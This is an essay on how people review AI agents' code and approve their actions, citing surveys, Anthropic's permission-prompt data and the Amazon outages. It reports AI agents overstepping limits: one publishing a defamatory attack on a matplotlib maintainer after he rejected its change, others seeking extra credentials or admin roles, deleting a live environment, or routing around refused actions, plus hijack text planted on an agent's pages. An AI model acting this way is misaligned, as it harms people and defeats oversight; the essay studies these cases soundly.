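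A machine can also repeat a dismissed suggestion with almost no effort. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) examined 16 AI review tools that projects can add to their GitHub repositories. Eleven of them reread the entire pull request on every run, so they could raise the same point again after each new batch of edits.

Sun and colleagues then compared how often comments from four of these tools led to changes with how often human comments did in the same 51 projects over the same period. They used language models to assess whether each comment was specific enough to act on and whether later edits dealt with it. On a sample of 150, these assessments agreed with human ones about 91% of the time. Zhong and colleagues counted only replacement code that a reviewer had written out in full. They treated a suggestion as adopted if the final code moved closer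 to it and the pull request merged.

| What the researchers counted | Human reviewers | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues: all comments that were specific and led to a change | 60% | 0.9% to 19.2%, depending on the tool |
| Sun and colleagues: specific comments with a clear outcome | about 79% | 9.2% |
| Zhong and colleagues: suggested code that developers adopted | 56.5% | 16.6% |

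Sun and colleagues studied tools that mostly ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are very old by the standards of December 2026. Zhong and colleagues' data run to late 2025 and include more capable agents, but the gap was still large.

In the newer study, developers adopted about as many suggestions from AI reviewers as from human reviewers, but they passed over far more of the AI suggestions. AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions, of which developers adopted 16.6%, or about 14,600. Human reviewers made 25,673, of which developers adopted about 14,500. Developers therefore passed over about five AI suggestions for every one they adopted, compared with fewer than one for human suggestions.

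Most of these refusals came without a reply. About 86% of the conversations that an AI reviewer opened ended with its first comment. People may still have read those comments. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 89% of the people who saw AI comments on pull requests they were reviewing said they had checked whether the comments were valid, and 4% said they mostly ignored them.

### Why people act on more human suggestions

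The simplest explanation is that the human suggestions were better. Zhong and colleagues found that, of 383 AI suggestions developers had answered but not adopted, 28.7% contained wrong code and another 24.0% addressed problems that a developer fixed in a different way. In one case, an AI reviewer warned that a missing qualifier would break the build, but the code already compiled. Among human reviewers' suggestions, developers most often adopted those that passed on knowledge of the project, accepting 76% of them.

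A rough calculation shows how much of the gap quality might explain. Suppose those two percentages held for every AI suggestion that developers turned down. Out of 100 suggestions, developers would adopt 16.6 as written. About 24 would be wrong, and another 20 would identify a real problem that somebody then fixed differently. Leaving out the wrong suggestions and counting the other fixes as successes gives

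(16.6 + 20.0) / (100 − 23.9) ≈ 48%

which is not far below the human figure of 56.5%. This is generous to the AI reviewers. The 383 cases all come from the minority of suggestions that got a reply, and the same adjustment would raise the human figure too.

Comparisons within a single tool also suggest that quality matters. In Sun and colleagues' data, developers acted on 16.4% of the most popular tool's specific comments when it ran on a GPT-4 model and 5.5% when it ran on GPT-3.5. A comment's layout matters less than its source. Developers acted on 23% of the AI comments that were mostly code, which are the easiest to apply, and on 71% of human comments that contained no code.

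Social obligation could explain part of the remaining difference. A developer who ignores a colleague's comment has to face her, and he may want her to take his own comments seriously. He is also more likely to respond to advice he asked for. With the same popular tool, developers acted on 12.8% of comments when someone had triggered the review by hand and 6.8% when it ran automatically. But people may request reviews mainly for changes they are unsure about, and comments on those changes would be more useful anyway.

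Human reviewers often have formal power too, since a colleague's request for changes can block the merge and an automated comment usually can't. An author may give in to a colleague because he needs her approval, rather than out of respect for her argument or politeness. This would also help explain why developers with less standing in a project act on more comments. Sun and colleagues found that developers with few earlier commits acted on 16% of specific AI comments, compared with 3% for the most experienced. For human comments the figures were about 80% and 61%, though the 61% is based on only 28 comments. Experienced developers may be better at judging advice, or they may be freer to ignore it.

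Zhong and colleagues leave open whether the gap comes from irrelevant suggestions, poor presentation or bias against automated changes. Researchers could separate these causes by posting identical suggestions under human and AI names and giving half of each group the power to block the merge, which neither study did.

### Politeness towards computers and distrust of algorithms

Research in psychology suggests that people may feel some social discomfort when they refuse a machine. In *Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999), Nass, Moon and Carney had people work with a computer and then rate its performance. People gave kinder ratings when they answered on that same computer than when they answered on another computer or on paper, much as they might soften a criticism made to someone's face. They denied afterwards that they had been polite to a machine.

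If this politeness carried over to code review, a reviewer might soften her comments to an agent, or even approve its work, without realising why. But the habit may have faded. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the original experiment, found no such politeness, and suggested that people treat machines socially only while the technology is new. That result may not apply to agents, which are newer than desktop computers and which thank reviewers and apologise. Still, the bluntness Rahman and colleagues' respondents reported is closer to Heyselaar's finding than to the original one.

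Distrust may also make a machine's work easier to refuse. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let people watch an algorithm make forecasts before choosing whether to rely on it. Those who had seen it make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. People lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistakes. Similarly, an interviewee in Newman and colleagues' study said the first versions of an automated reviewer were "super noisy", so people would go on ignoring it. If the tool later flagged the double charge in the retry rule, they might dismiss that too.

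By contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm Appreciation* that people often gave more weight to the same numerical advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. In a later study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Developers can nearly always edit a suggestion, which may be one reason so many of the unadopted suggestions in Zhong and colleagues' sample led to a different fix.

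Forecasting also differs from reviewing because nobody can check a forecast until the event has happened, while a reviewer can read the code and run it. She therefore has better evidence than her general opinion of machines. That may be why the AI label had no clear effect on what reviewers accepted in the experiment by Singh and colleagues.

### When the refused change comes back

The argument that a machine's change is easier to reject than a colleague's is strongest at the moment of rejection. The reviewer needn't worry about hurting the agent's feelings or working with it afterwards, and she can write a few blunt words instead of a long, careful explanation. The difference shrinks if a colleague is waiting for the change, and it may disappear once the agent submits the change again.

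Suppose a reviewer needs 20 minutes to check a change to a retry rule properly, and a colleague needs a day to rework it after a rejection. The colleague has a good reason to get it right before resubmitting it, and the reviewer won't see it again until the next day. If an agent needs only five minutes, it can submit three more attempts that morning and take up another hour of the reviewer's time, with almost no effort or expense for whoever is running it. Rejection used to slow the flow of poor changes by making their authors do more work, but with an agent most of the extra work falls on the reviewer. At least one agent has also responded to the rejection of its pull request by publishing an attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a plotting library.

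Persistence can have good results too. Sun and colleagues describe an AI reviewer that asked for a stricter test of a function that thins out time-series data. The developer, who had 186 earlier commits in the project, refused because thinning naturally drops some points. The tool replied that the data should still cover the same period. He refused again because rounding would make an exact comparison fail. The tool then proposed a comparison that allowed a difference of 0.02 seconds, and he adopted it. A colleague might have dropped the subject after the first refusal to avoid conflict. Without the developer's technical reasons for each refusal, the tool would have had no basis for revising its proposal.

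The tool could use both of his reasons because they were in the same conversation. An agent that starts a new task next month may not have access to them. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees blocked a pull request and received a very similar one a month later. The colleague who wrote the retry rule would probably remember an argument about double charges because it was unpleasant.

The wider survey doesn't suggest that this has become more common. 24% of respondents said the same kinds of mistakes now recurred more often across pull requests, while 32% said less often. The results were similar for authors whose revisions failed to address the reviewer's comments (24% and 31%). The interviewees' heavy review loads may explain why their accounts differ from the survey, and some of them worked with old code that AI handles badly. People also forget what reviewers tell them, and a good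 agent may follow a comment more faithfully than a busy colleague would.

Teams can make a rejection affect later work by writing the reason for it into the instruction files that agents load before they start. One of Rahman and colleagues' respondents does this after every comment that leads to a meaningful change in the code. This doesn't always work. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 17% said that AI reviewers repeated mistakes at least half the time despite earlier instructions to avoid them.

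An instruction can also outlast the reason for it. One interviewee found that agents sometimes follow documented decisions more strictly than anyone intended. If the payment team writes "never retry a charge" after the argument about the retry rule, agents may keep obeying it after the bank starts discarding duplicates. "Don't retry a charge unless both attempts carry the same key and the bank discards duplicates" takes longer to write, but it shows future agents and new colleagues when a retry would be safe.

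## Pressure on reviewers to approve

People are usually waiting for an agent's change, so a reviewer can feel pressure to approve it even though the agent has no feelings to hurt. The developer who asked for the change wants to start the next task, and a manager may have promised a date. They can make it hard for the reviewer to refuse, even if nobody disputes her right to do so.

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 41% of respondents said that at least half the time they felt pressure to review faster. Of the 21 problems in that part of the survey, only oversized changes were more common. Among respondents who had reviewed code before AI-assisted authoring, 42% felt this pressure more often than before, 13% felt it less often, and the remaining 45% noticed no difference.

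Pressure to review quickly tends to favour approval. A reviewer can approve a change with one click, but to refuse it she has to find reasons and write them down, and the change will probably come back for another review.

### What a day's delay costs the reviewer

Suppose the reviewer of the retry rule thinks there is a 10% chance that it will charge customers twice, which would cost the company $50,000 to fix. The expected loss from approving it now is $5,000. A colleague who knows the bank's system is back tomorrow, and one more day of failed payments costs $1,000, so the company is better off waiting for the colleague.

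It may look different to the reviewer. If she waits, the developer will be annoyed with her this afternoon and her manager will ask why the fix is late. If she approves, there is a 90% chance that nothing goes wrong, and if something does, several people will share the blame weeks later. Considering only her own interests, she approves when

p × b < d

where p is the probability of a fault, b is what the fault would cost her personally, and d is what holding up the change would cost her personally. Pressure raises d without changing p. She may therefore approve a change she seriously doubts, having judged the risk correctly.

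The most direct pressure on a reviewer to approve comes from an author who is waiting. Some of the developers Newman and colleagues interviewed felt pressured because they wanted to unblock colleagues, and others because authors pushed them. One said of authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Agents also make the wait more noticeable. If a change takes two days to write and one to review, review is a third of the total time. If an agent writes the change in twenty minutes, the same day of review is nearly all of the total time.

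Some authors ask for a review before checking the change themselves. One interviewee described colleagues who push out whatever the agent produced and expect reviewers to do the checking. A reviewer who sends such a change back appears to be causing the delay, even though the author caused it by not checking the change first.

Authors don't seem to have become ruder, though. In the survey, 31% said authors disrespected their time less often than before, and 22% said more often. The extra pressure may come mostly from the queue, because reviewers who know that everyone is waiting longer feel a stronger need to let people get on with their work.

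A slow reviewer can also lose the chance to decide. Fifteen percent of respondents said that pull requests they had wanted to review were merged without them at least half the time. If a team requires only one approval, a faster colleague can give it while the careful reviewer is still reading.

Teammates' habits affect d too. On a team where most people approve within the hour, someone who takes a day looks obstructive, even if her reviews are the only ones that find anything. If she refuses a change, she also implies that the colleague who approved a similar one last week was careless. In the survey, 22% said that differing expectations of review caused friction at least half the time. About as many said this friction had become more common (25%) as said it had become less common (23%), so there is no clear sign that AI has made it worse.

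### Managers' expectations and merge quotas

One interviewee told Newman and colleagues that "leaders just assume that AI can do something in 40 minutes" and that nobody allows for the time it takes to review code. If a change is scheduled to take 40 minutes and the review alone takes two hours, the work finishes late however well everyone does it. The reviewer is the easiest person to blame because she handled it last.

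The company that ordered its engineers to double their output set a numerical target of this kind for everyone. Other targets apply to individuals. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees mentioned having "to merge 3 PRs a week", and interviewees thought such numbers may count for more in performance reviews.

A quota like this discourages refusals in two ways. The hours a reviewer spends on other people's changes don't count towards her own quota of three, and she needs her colleagues' approval to merge her changes. If she rejects a colleague's third change on a Friday afternoon, he misses his target, and next Friday he may review one of hers. Both have a reason to be lenient, even if they never discuss it.

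The quota does make it easier for a reviewer to object that a change is too large. An author who splits the change into three gets three merges, so he may be glad to do it.

A target for review time would put even more direct pressure on reviewers to approve if the time is measured until approval, because every request for changes would lengthen it. Newman and colleagues warn that targets for review time, lines of code or the number of pull requests can create perverse incentives, and that AI makes them all trivial to game.

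They also asked developers which remedies their teams had tried and which two had helped most. Management had encouraged or rewarded reviewing in 27% of cases, and 16% of respondents put this in their top two. Meetings or messages about review norms were nearly as common (22%), but only 3% of respondents put them in their top two. So about six in ten developers whose management had encouraged or rewarded reviewing rated this among the most helpful remedies, compared with about one in seven for meetings or messages.

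These ratings are opinions, but they make sense. A meeting about careful reviewing doesn't make it easier to hold up a colleague's change. If reviewing counts in a reviewer's performance review, she at least gets some credit for the time.

### Whether the pressure changes verdicts

Reviewers can feel pressure without giving in to it. Interviewees told Newman and colleagues that pressure could lead to shallow or missed reviews, and about a third of survey respondents said they often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted. But the published percentages don't show whether the respondents who felt hurried were the same ones who reviewed less thoroughly, and the survey didn't count how many changes respondents approved.

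The strictest reviewers could be the ones who feel the most pressure to approve, because people repeatedly chase a reviewer who regularly holds up changes, but not one who approves everything within a minute.

In records of actual reviews, human review became less common at the company with the doubling target, but slower and stricter at the firms that Chen and Stratton studied. Volume rose in both cases, so neither result isolates the effect of hurrying reviewers.

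An earlier approval may influence whether a second reviewer looks at a change at all. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 41% of respondents said they first assess a pull request to decide whether to review it in depth, wait or skip it. They consider, among other things, how many reviews other people have done and how thorough those reviews are.

Approving a change because another reviewer already has can save time, but the second approval may then add little. If two reviewers each catch half of all faults, independently of each other, together they miss a quarter. If the second approves only because the first did, they miss half, though the record still shows two approvals.

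Habit could have a similar effect. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu and colleagues, 2026), cited by Newman and colleagues, describes rising approval and declining scrutiny in human review of agents' code. A reviewer can get used to approving without anyone rushing her, so a rising approval rate doesn't by itself show that pressure is the cause.

The evidence on seniority is more direct, though still incomplete. In the experiment by Butler and colleagues, participants rated the same code higher when it carried a senior engineer's name, but the engineer was fictional and participants didn't have to approve or refuse the code. A junior engineer who refuses the work of a real principal engineer, perhaps one with a say in her promotion, has more to lose than those participants did.

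### An agent's attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Volunteers who maintain open source projects usually have no manager setting quotas, but anyone can criticise their decisions in public. In February 2026 an AI agent publicly criticised Scott Shambaugh's decisions as a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib, which has about 130 million downloads a month.

Shambaugh had noticed that matplotlib might run slightly faster if it used a different function to combine lists of coordinates. Instead of making the change, he wrote it up as an issue, a public description of work to be done, and the project labelled it a good first issue for newcomers. He says in a follow-up post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, that measuring the gain and describing the solution took him longer than writing the code would have. He did it so that an inexperienced programmer could learn how the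 project works on a task with little at stake.

An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun took the task. It ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people run an agent on their own computer with little supervision. NDTV's *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected* dates the agent's pull request to 10 February. The agent had found three places where it judged the replacement safe. The existing function alternates x and y values in memory, while the replacement copies each list as a block and then changes how the program reads the result. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026) reports that this cut the time from 20.63 to 13.18 millionths of a second, a reduction of 36%.

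Shambaugh closed the pull request. Mossdorf reports in *WTF* that he explained that the agent's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and that the issue was meant for human contributors. Matplotlib also requires a person to be involved in any new code and able to show that they understand it. Fuqua notes in *agentic smack down* that this still permits AI assistance, and quotes another maintainer, Tim Hoffmann, on the reason for the rule: "Agents change the cost balance between generating and reviewing code."

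The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", and linked to it in the pull request thread. After searching Shambaugh's past contributions, it accused him of hypocrisy because the project had accepted a 25% speed improvement from him but not the agent's 36% improvement. It also claimed he felt threatened by AI and was protecting his "little fiefdom". Shambaugh's first account, which the AI Incident Database reproduces as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), adds that the agent presented invented details as fact and looked up personal information about him.

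He replied in the thread that speed was one goal among several, along with trust, the burden on reviewers and the health of the community. He wrote that whoever had deployed the agent was responsible for its conduct, and that an attack like this would normally lead to an immediate ban, but he held off to see how the situation developed. He also said that a contributor who disagrees with a decision should first ask for an explanation. The maintainers later locked the thread.

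By 12 February the agent had published an apology, a copy of which is kept as Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (2026). The agent wrote that it had "crossed a line" and should have asked for clarification. The original attack stayed online, and the agent kept submitting changes to other projects.

### Whether the code deserved to be merged

Shambaugh refused the change because of who had submitted it and what the issue was for, without finding a fault in the code. The agent was right that he hadn't followed its slogan, "Judge the code, not the coder". But its argument holds only if the issue existed just to get code written. Shambaugh could have written that code himself in less time, but he wanted a newcomer to learn something and perhaps stay, and the agent's pull request couldn't achieve that. Fuqua compares it to a robot "showing up to a volunteer orientation and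 eating all the sandwiches".

After further discussion, the maintainers also decided that the gain depended too much on the particular machine and wasn't worth pursuing, so they would not have merged the change anyway.

A commenter on Shambaugh's blog replied that a human newcomer would also have wasted their time, and that Shambaugh could have avoided the quarrel by rejecting the code for its performance. Another answered that a person would at least have learned from the feedback. A newcomer might have learned how to test a speed improvement on several machines, but they would also have been disappointed, and with a better-chosen issue they would have written code that people used. Rejecting the change on technical grounds would have taken more of the reviewers' time, which the policy was supposed to save.

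### Who was behind the agent

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. They called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They ran it on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several companies. They said they rarely sent it more than five to ten words, often telling it to answer comments itself, and that they neither ordered the attack nor read it beforehand. When the agent reported the negative reaction, they told it to "act more professional". They left it running for six days after the attack.

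The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality. It contained a description of the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructions not to "stand down" when right, but also not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when some of the lines had appeared.

In his last post on the case, Shambaugh's informed guess is a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. His evidence that the agent acted without direction includes activity data he had published earlier, which show it working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. He places the attack eight hours into that stretch. But the operator could have sent the agent instructions at any time, and nobody has verified the operator's statement.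 Willison (2026) thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this on its own, but pointed out that prompting one to do it is also trivial. After Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, it stopped being active on GitHub.

### What the attack cost the reviewer

The pull request stayed closed despite the attack, but the attack made refusing it a burden for Shambaugh. Closing the pull request was routine, but he then spent hours that day writing a public reply. By his estimate, about a quarter of the online comments he saw supported the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its post. The technology news site Ars Technica covered the story with false quotations from him, and later admitted that AI had made them up.

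Shambaugh was also unusually well prepared. He knew how these agents worked, had removed his personal details from commercial databases and had time to respond. He believes the same attack would succeed against someone more vulnerable. That is plausible, but his case can't confirm it because he kept refusing.

One case can't show how often agents attack reviewers, and public cases are a biased sample because a maintainer who gets a threatening message may quietly merge the change, and nobody else may hear about it. But other maintainers know about this case, and some may consider the small chance of public abuse when they next decide whether to close an agent's pull request.

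### Pressure to refuse AI-authored work

If Shambaugh had merged the change, he might have drawn criticism from different people. Most of the comments he saw did not support the agent. One reader of his blog reported that people had filled the agent's pages with text designed to make AI models refuse to work, and with attempts to hijack the agent. A maintainer who accepts agents' changes in that atmosphere can also expect complaints, which create pressure to refuse changes rather than approve them.

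Formal policies are milder than this hostility suggests. Rahman and colleagues cite Hora and Robbes, who found policies on AI in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure of AI use. Most of these projects would therefore accept good code that a person wrote with an agent, but would reject code from an agent working unattended.

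Respondents to the survey by Rahman and colleagues did not treat AI authorship by itself as a reason to reject a change, although many said they would block one over an unresolved doubt. Some of the changes they block this way will be correct, but a reviewer who believes her colleagues despise generated code has little reason to spend an hour checking whether a doubtful change is sound.

A rule against unattended agents will also keep out some good code, and whether that is worth it depends on how good the agents are. If an agent's change takes 20 minutes to review and one in five is worth merging, a volunteer with four hours a week can review 12 changes and merge two or three. If a newcomer's change takes 40 minutes and half are worth merging, the same volunteer can review six and merge three, and one of the newcomers may become a maintainer.

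With these numbers the project loses nothing by turning agents away. If four in five of the agents' changes were worth merging, the same four hours would yield nine or ten good changes, and the project would lose a lot by keeping the rule. Shambaugh told the agent that matplotlib's policies would adapt as AI became more capable and reliable. A project that keeps its rule out of anger could fail to notice when the rule is no longer worth keeping.

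### Fairness to newcomers

Reviewers who distrust generated code can also turn people away. Newcomers are most at risk because they have no track record to counter the suspicion that an agent did all the work. There are many of them. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Pinto and colleagues in which casual contributors made up 49% of contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote under 2% of commits. A project could lose many of them without a visible drop in output, and would notice only later that fewer people were becoming maintainers.

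Steinmacher and colleagues surveyed contributors whose pull requests had not been accepted, and about 30% said the experience had demotivated them or put them off contributing again. Afroz and colleagues estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors had fallen, which suggests that more people are now having pull requests turned down. The estimate doesn't establish how many of them deserved a different outcome, since low-effort submissions have probably increased too.

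Rahman and colleagues describe a framework by German and colleagues that divides fairness in code review into four parts: the outcomes, the consistency of the procedure, the way people are treated, and the openness of the reasons. A project can be fair in one respect and unfair in another. Matplotlib's rule treated the agent differently from a person, but the project had published it in advance and Shambaugh gave his reason. A maintainer who closes a newcomer's pull request without comment because its description reads like a chatbot's may have made the right decision about the code, but the newcomer can't tell which rule they broke or whether it applies to anyone else.

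The suspicion may also be wrong. Rahman and colleagues point out that one newcomer can use AI heavily and still understand, test and take responsibility for the result, while another leaves all of that to the maintainers. A contributor writing in a second language may use AI only to polish the description, and so look more suspicious than a native speaker who generated the code with AI and described it in two careless sentences.

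Newcomers can overcome this, because the survey's respondents judged them mainly by their part in the current review, and a newcomer can answer a question well on the first day if somebody asks one. Li and colleagues, whom Rahman and colleagues also cite, found that contributors sometimes abandon pull requests because nobody from the project responds. Asking "What happens here if the list is empty?" before closing a doubtful pull request takes a maintainer perhaps two minutes. An agent may write the answer, but the question gives a newcomer who understands the code a chance to show it.

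## Approving AI actions on live systems

A maintainer can leave a pull request she has doubts about open for a day while she waits for an answer, and the software keeps running as before. Before an agent runs a command on a live system, it shows a permission prompt, which requests a person's approval for that action. The person is often busy with something else and answers within seconds.

A command that an agent runs can delete records, restart a service or send a password to an outside server without changing the pull request the agent submits afterwards. Undoing the merge doesn't restore records that the command deleted.

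Developers who review code carefully don't necessarily take the same care with commands. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among the others, 67% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, developers who inspect line-by-line changes reported approving destructive commands less casually. These are self-reports, and the researchers discarded about two thirds of the submissions, mostly because people had finished the survey too quickly.

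### From a command to its effect

Suppose the retry rule from the earlier example has charged some customers twice. A developer asks an agent to prepare the test database for another round of tests. The agent writes a short script that deletes old duplicate charges and tries to run it with the command `python prepare_tests.py`.

The program that runs the agent first checks the command against any stored rules, which may allow it, forbid it or require asking the developer. If a rule requires asking, or no rule covers the command, the program pauses the agent and shows the developer the command. She can usually approve it once, approve it and stop the program from asking about similar commands, or refuse. If she approves, the command runs immediately.

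The command's text doesn't show that it deletes data. Its effect depends on the script it runs and on a configuration file that names the database. If that file names the live database, the script deletes the record of which customers the company still has to refund. The developer also can't see how many charges the script would delete or whether a recent backup exists.

She could find out by having the script print the database's name and count the matching charges without deleting them. That might take two minutes, which is reasonable before a deletion. But according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers get permission prompts for dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. At two minutes each, 100 prompts would take more than three hours.

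Developers therefore decide which prompts deserve attention. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. About three quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Reading selectively is a sensible way to save time, but it fails when the prompt doesn't show that a command will delete something.

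A refusal can be ambiguous. One interviewee refused several requests from OpenAI's agent Codex, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method respected the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people choose between refusing a single action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, if a developer refuses only a script that deletes charges, the agent may try to delete them with a direct database command. If she rules out deleting the charges, the agent should use neither method.

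### Lasting permissions and inherited access

When a user tells an agent to stop asking for approval, that decision also applies to later commands. A developer who is tired of approving test runs might allow every command that starts with `python`. The agent could then run any Python script it writes without asking, including one that deletes or uploads files.

Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). It reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% have nearly equivalent rules, such as allowing all Python. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

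Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference. A third of their survey respondents said they had become less careful about requests over time, and interviewees described clicking through prompts when tired or late. A tool that learns from those clicks could permanently allow actions that users approved without much thought.

The damage an approved command can do depends on the account it runs under. Salerno and colleagues note that agents have to rely on the operating system's permissions, which were not designed for fine-grained control of agents. An agent often works with the access rights and saved passwords of the engineer who started it. An engineer may need the right to change a live database for emergency repairs, but an agent that inherits that right can also use it during routine work, such as preparing tests.

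Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several cases from the company's incident log. One agent hit a login error and searched configuration files for other access tokens, and another tried to restructure a production database. In a case from the August article, a user asked for read-only access to billing data and the agent sought a role with full administrative control.

A team can avoid some of this by giving the agent its own account, without permission to delete anything in production. The developer might still approve the wrong script, but the database would reject the deletion.

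### What a 97% approval rate means

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts according to Anthropic's document on building auto mode, and 97% according to its August 2026 article. In the article, Anthropic argues that such a high rate suggests many people click reflexively, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The approval rate alone can't separate careful users from careless ones. It equals

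1 − d × c − (1 − d) × f

where d is the share of requests that are dangerous, c is the share of dangerous requests that the user refuses, and f is the share of harmless requests that the user refuses. Suppose one request in 100 is dangerous and nobody refuses a harmless one. A perfect reviewer would approve 99%, and a reviewer who misses most of the dangerous requests would approve 99.9%. Both rates are above 97%, so the users in Anthropic's data could be vigilant, or they could be refusing harmless commands and approving dangerous ones.

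Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes the work in ordinary language, but people may also reject plans over matters of taste unrelated to safety.

To measure vigilance directly, Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

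This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the 97% figure, but the testers were working in an environment built for the study. They had no code or customers of their own to protect, and some may have assumed that nothing there could do real harm. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline over a session is based on comparing different people. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it published the results to support its decision to make auto mode the default on several plans.

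Experienced users may supervise an agent differently rather than less. The newsletter Resilient Cyber describes Anthropic data in which newer users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Interrupting works well when an agent spends ten minutes on the wrong refactor, but a deletion that takes a second is finished before anyone can interrupt it.

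Wu and colleagues found little sign that knowing the risks makes people check more. Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't aware of one. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also approve more prompts. Developers on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone or stop vital operations, reported more approval without close review than other developers for six of the seven action types.

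Auto mode can also misjudge what a user has agreed to. In an earlier test, its automated check missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the branch's history.

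Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, but this helps only if they review more carefully than the testers did.

### The Cost Explorer disruption

A dispute over an outage at Amazon involved many of these problems. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, had let its Kiro coding agent make certain changes in mid-December 2025. According to The Standard's summary, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the AI tools reportedly had an operator's permissions and that AWS didn't require a second person to review their changes.

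Amazon rejected the account of the cause. It blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It said the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of its 39 geographic regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. Amazon then introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. In this statement, it neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

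The newspaper had also reported a second incident. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The Financial Times later reported that Amazon said the second incident had no impact on a "customer facing AWS service". Both replies can be true if something happened but didn't disrupt AWS.

The two explanations of the December event are also compatible. If both are accurate, the misconfigured role allowed the deletion and the agent chose to attempt it. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could also have deleted the environment. An engineer who knew that customers depended on it might have looked for a smaller repair first, but that is a guess.

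It isn't publicly known whether anyone saw a prompt for the deletion. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that Amazon referred to "broader permissions than expected". An engineer could have approved the command without realising what it would delete, or approved the whole task earlier. A better prompt might prevent the first mistake, and narrower access rights would limit the damage in either case.

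Engadget also reports that Amazon's leaders wanted 80% of developers to use AI tools for coding every week and tracked adoption closely. A target like this gives engineers a reason to hand work to an agent, but nothing published shows that it led anyone to use Kiro for the December change.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app went down for nearly six hours, and customers couldn't check out or see prices. Amazon attributed the outage to a "software code deployment". Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that it was one of four high-severity incidents in a week.

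The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note for the meeting that described a "trend of incidents" in recent months, with "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The note also listed new uses of generative AI for which the company hadn't fully established safeguards. The newspaper reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, added in the note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. According to Roytburg, the newspaper saw two versions of the document, and the reference to AI-assisted changes was gone by the time of the meeting.

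Amazon denied much of this. It said that only one of the incidents discussed had involved AI tools, and that none had involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. Amazon also said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false, and that AWS wasn't involved.

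Other documents, reported by NDTV citing Business Insider, describe a 90-day safety programme for about 335 systems whose failure can directly affect customers. Engineers would have to document changes to these systems and get two reviews, regardless of who wrote the code. In one of the documents, Treadwell called this "controlled friction".

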